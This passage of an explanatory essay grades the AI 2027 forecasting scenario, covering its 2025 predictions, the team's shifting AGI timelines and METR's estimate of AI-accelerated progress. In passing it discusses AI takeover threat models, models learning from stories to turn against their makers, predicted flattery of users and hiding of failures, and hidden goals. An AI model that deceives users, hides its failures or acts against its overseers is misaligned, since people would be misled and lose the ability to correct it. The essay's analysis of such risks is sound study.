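Critics also worry that such stories could be self-fulfilling. Officials who read that a few months' lead decides everything might race harder, even though Kokotajlo and colleagues say their scenario is not a recommendation. AI models might also learn to behave like Agent-4 from stories in their training data. AI Futures Project responds to this second concern in a post called *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Developers could remove the stories from the data, and if a few stories could turn a model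 against its makers, that would be a good reason to doubt that anyone knew how to align it.

### How the predictions have done

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found progress about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged their own predictions more harshly in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

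| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |
| Leader's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Participants in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected higher scores on SWE-bench than AI achieved and underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

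One measure fell far below the 65% average. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the team's own estimate, AI's speed-up of software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. The average came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and datacentre construction, which are less directly connected to what AI can do in practice. One of the scenario's writers replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

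The team's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions, although the milestones are not quite the same:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI; Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is 2029, and Lifland's is in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves to mid-2028 |
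| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The April change appeared in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

The November change was much larger. After investigating Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined set of tests. It guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, therefore concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. This put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

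They now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. Many others remain sceptical.

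METR's estimate was the biggest single reason for the update, and it is quite uncertain. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how hard it assumed the tests were. It also judged that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that METR removed the specific evidence for this from the public report.

Less than three months before this result, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. This supports titotal's complaint that the team understated its uncertainty, though progress was faster than the model predicted.

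### What a good record on capabilities can confirm

If the capability forecasts in *AI 2027* keep proving correct, the systems its plot requires are more likely to exist soon. Suppose the chance of having such systems by 2030 rises from 30% to 70%, and the five premises still have a 17% chance of all holding once the systems exist. The chance of having the systems by 2030 and all five premises holding then rises from 5% to 12%. Faster progress may also raise the 17% a little by leaving less time for alignment research, but benchmark scores can't be used to predict how a committee would vote.

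Both endings share the same events in 2025 and 2026, so a correct prediction about those years supports equally the ending in which everyone dies and the one in which the committee slows down.

Some of the graded predictions do bear on the premises. American companies were closer together than the scenario assumed, which supports the first premise, but not the claim that a close race makes them careless. The scenario also predicted that by late 2025 models would flatter their users and, in some staged demonstrations, hide their failures. It expected that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, may be a counterexample to this last prediction.

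None of this shows whether later systems will have hidden goals. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Companies' responses to faults, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, are better evidence about the fourth premise than coding tests are.

Kokotajlo's previous scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was more accurate about the technology than about its effect on people. In 2021 he correctly predicted AI that reasons step by step, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. He also expected propaganda written by AI to become a powerful political force, but a co-author of *AI 2027* has since acknowledged that it "hasn't been as effective as feared". This difference matters here because most of the five premises are about what people will do.
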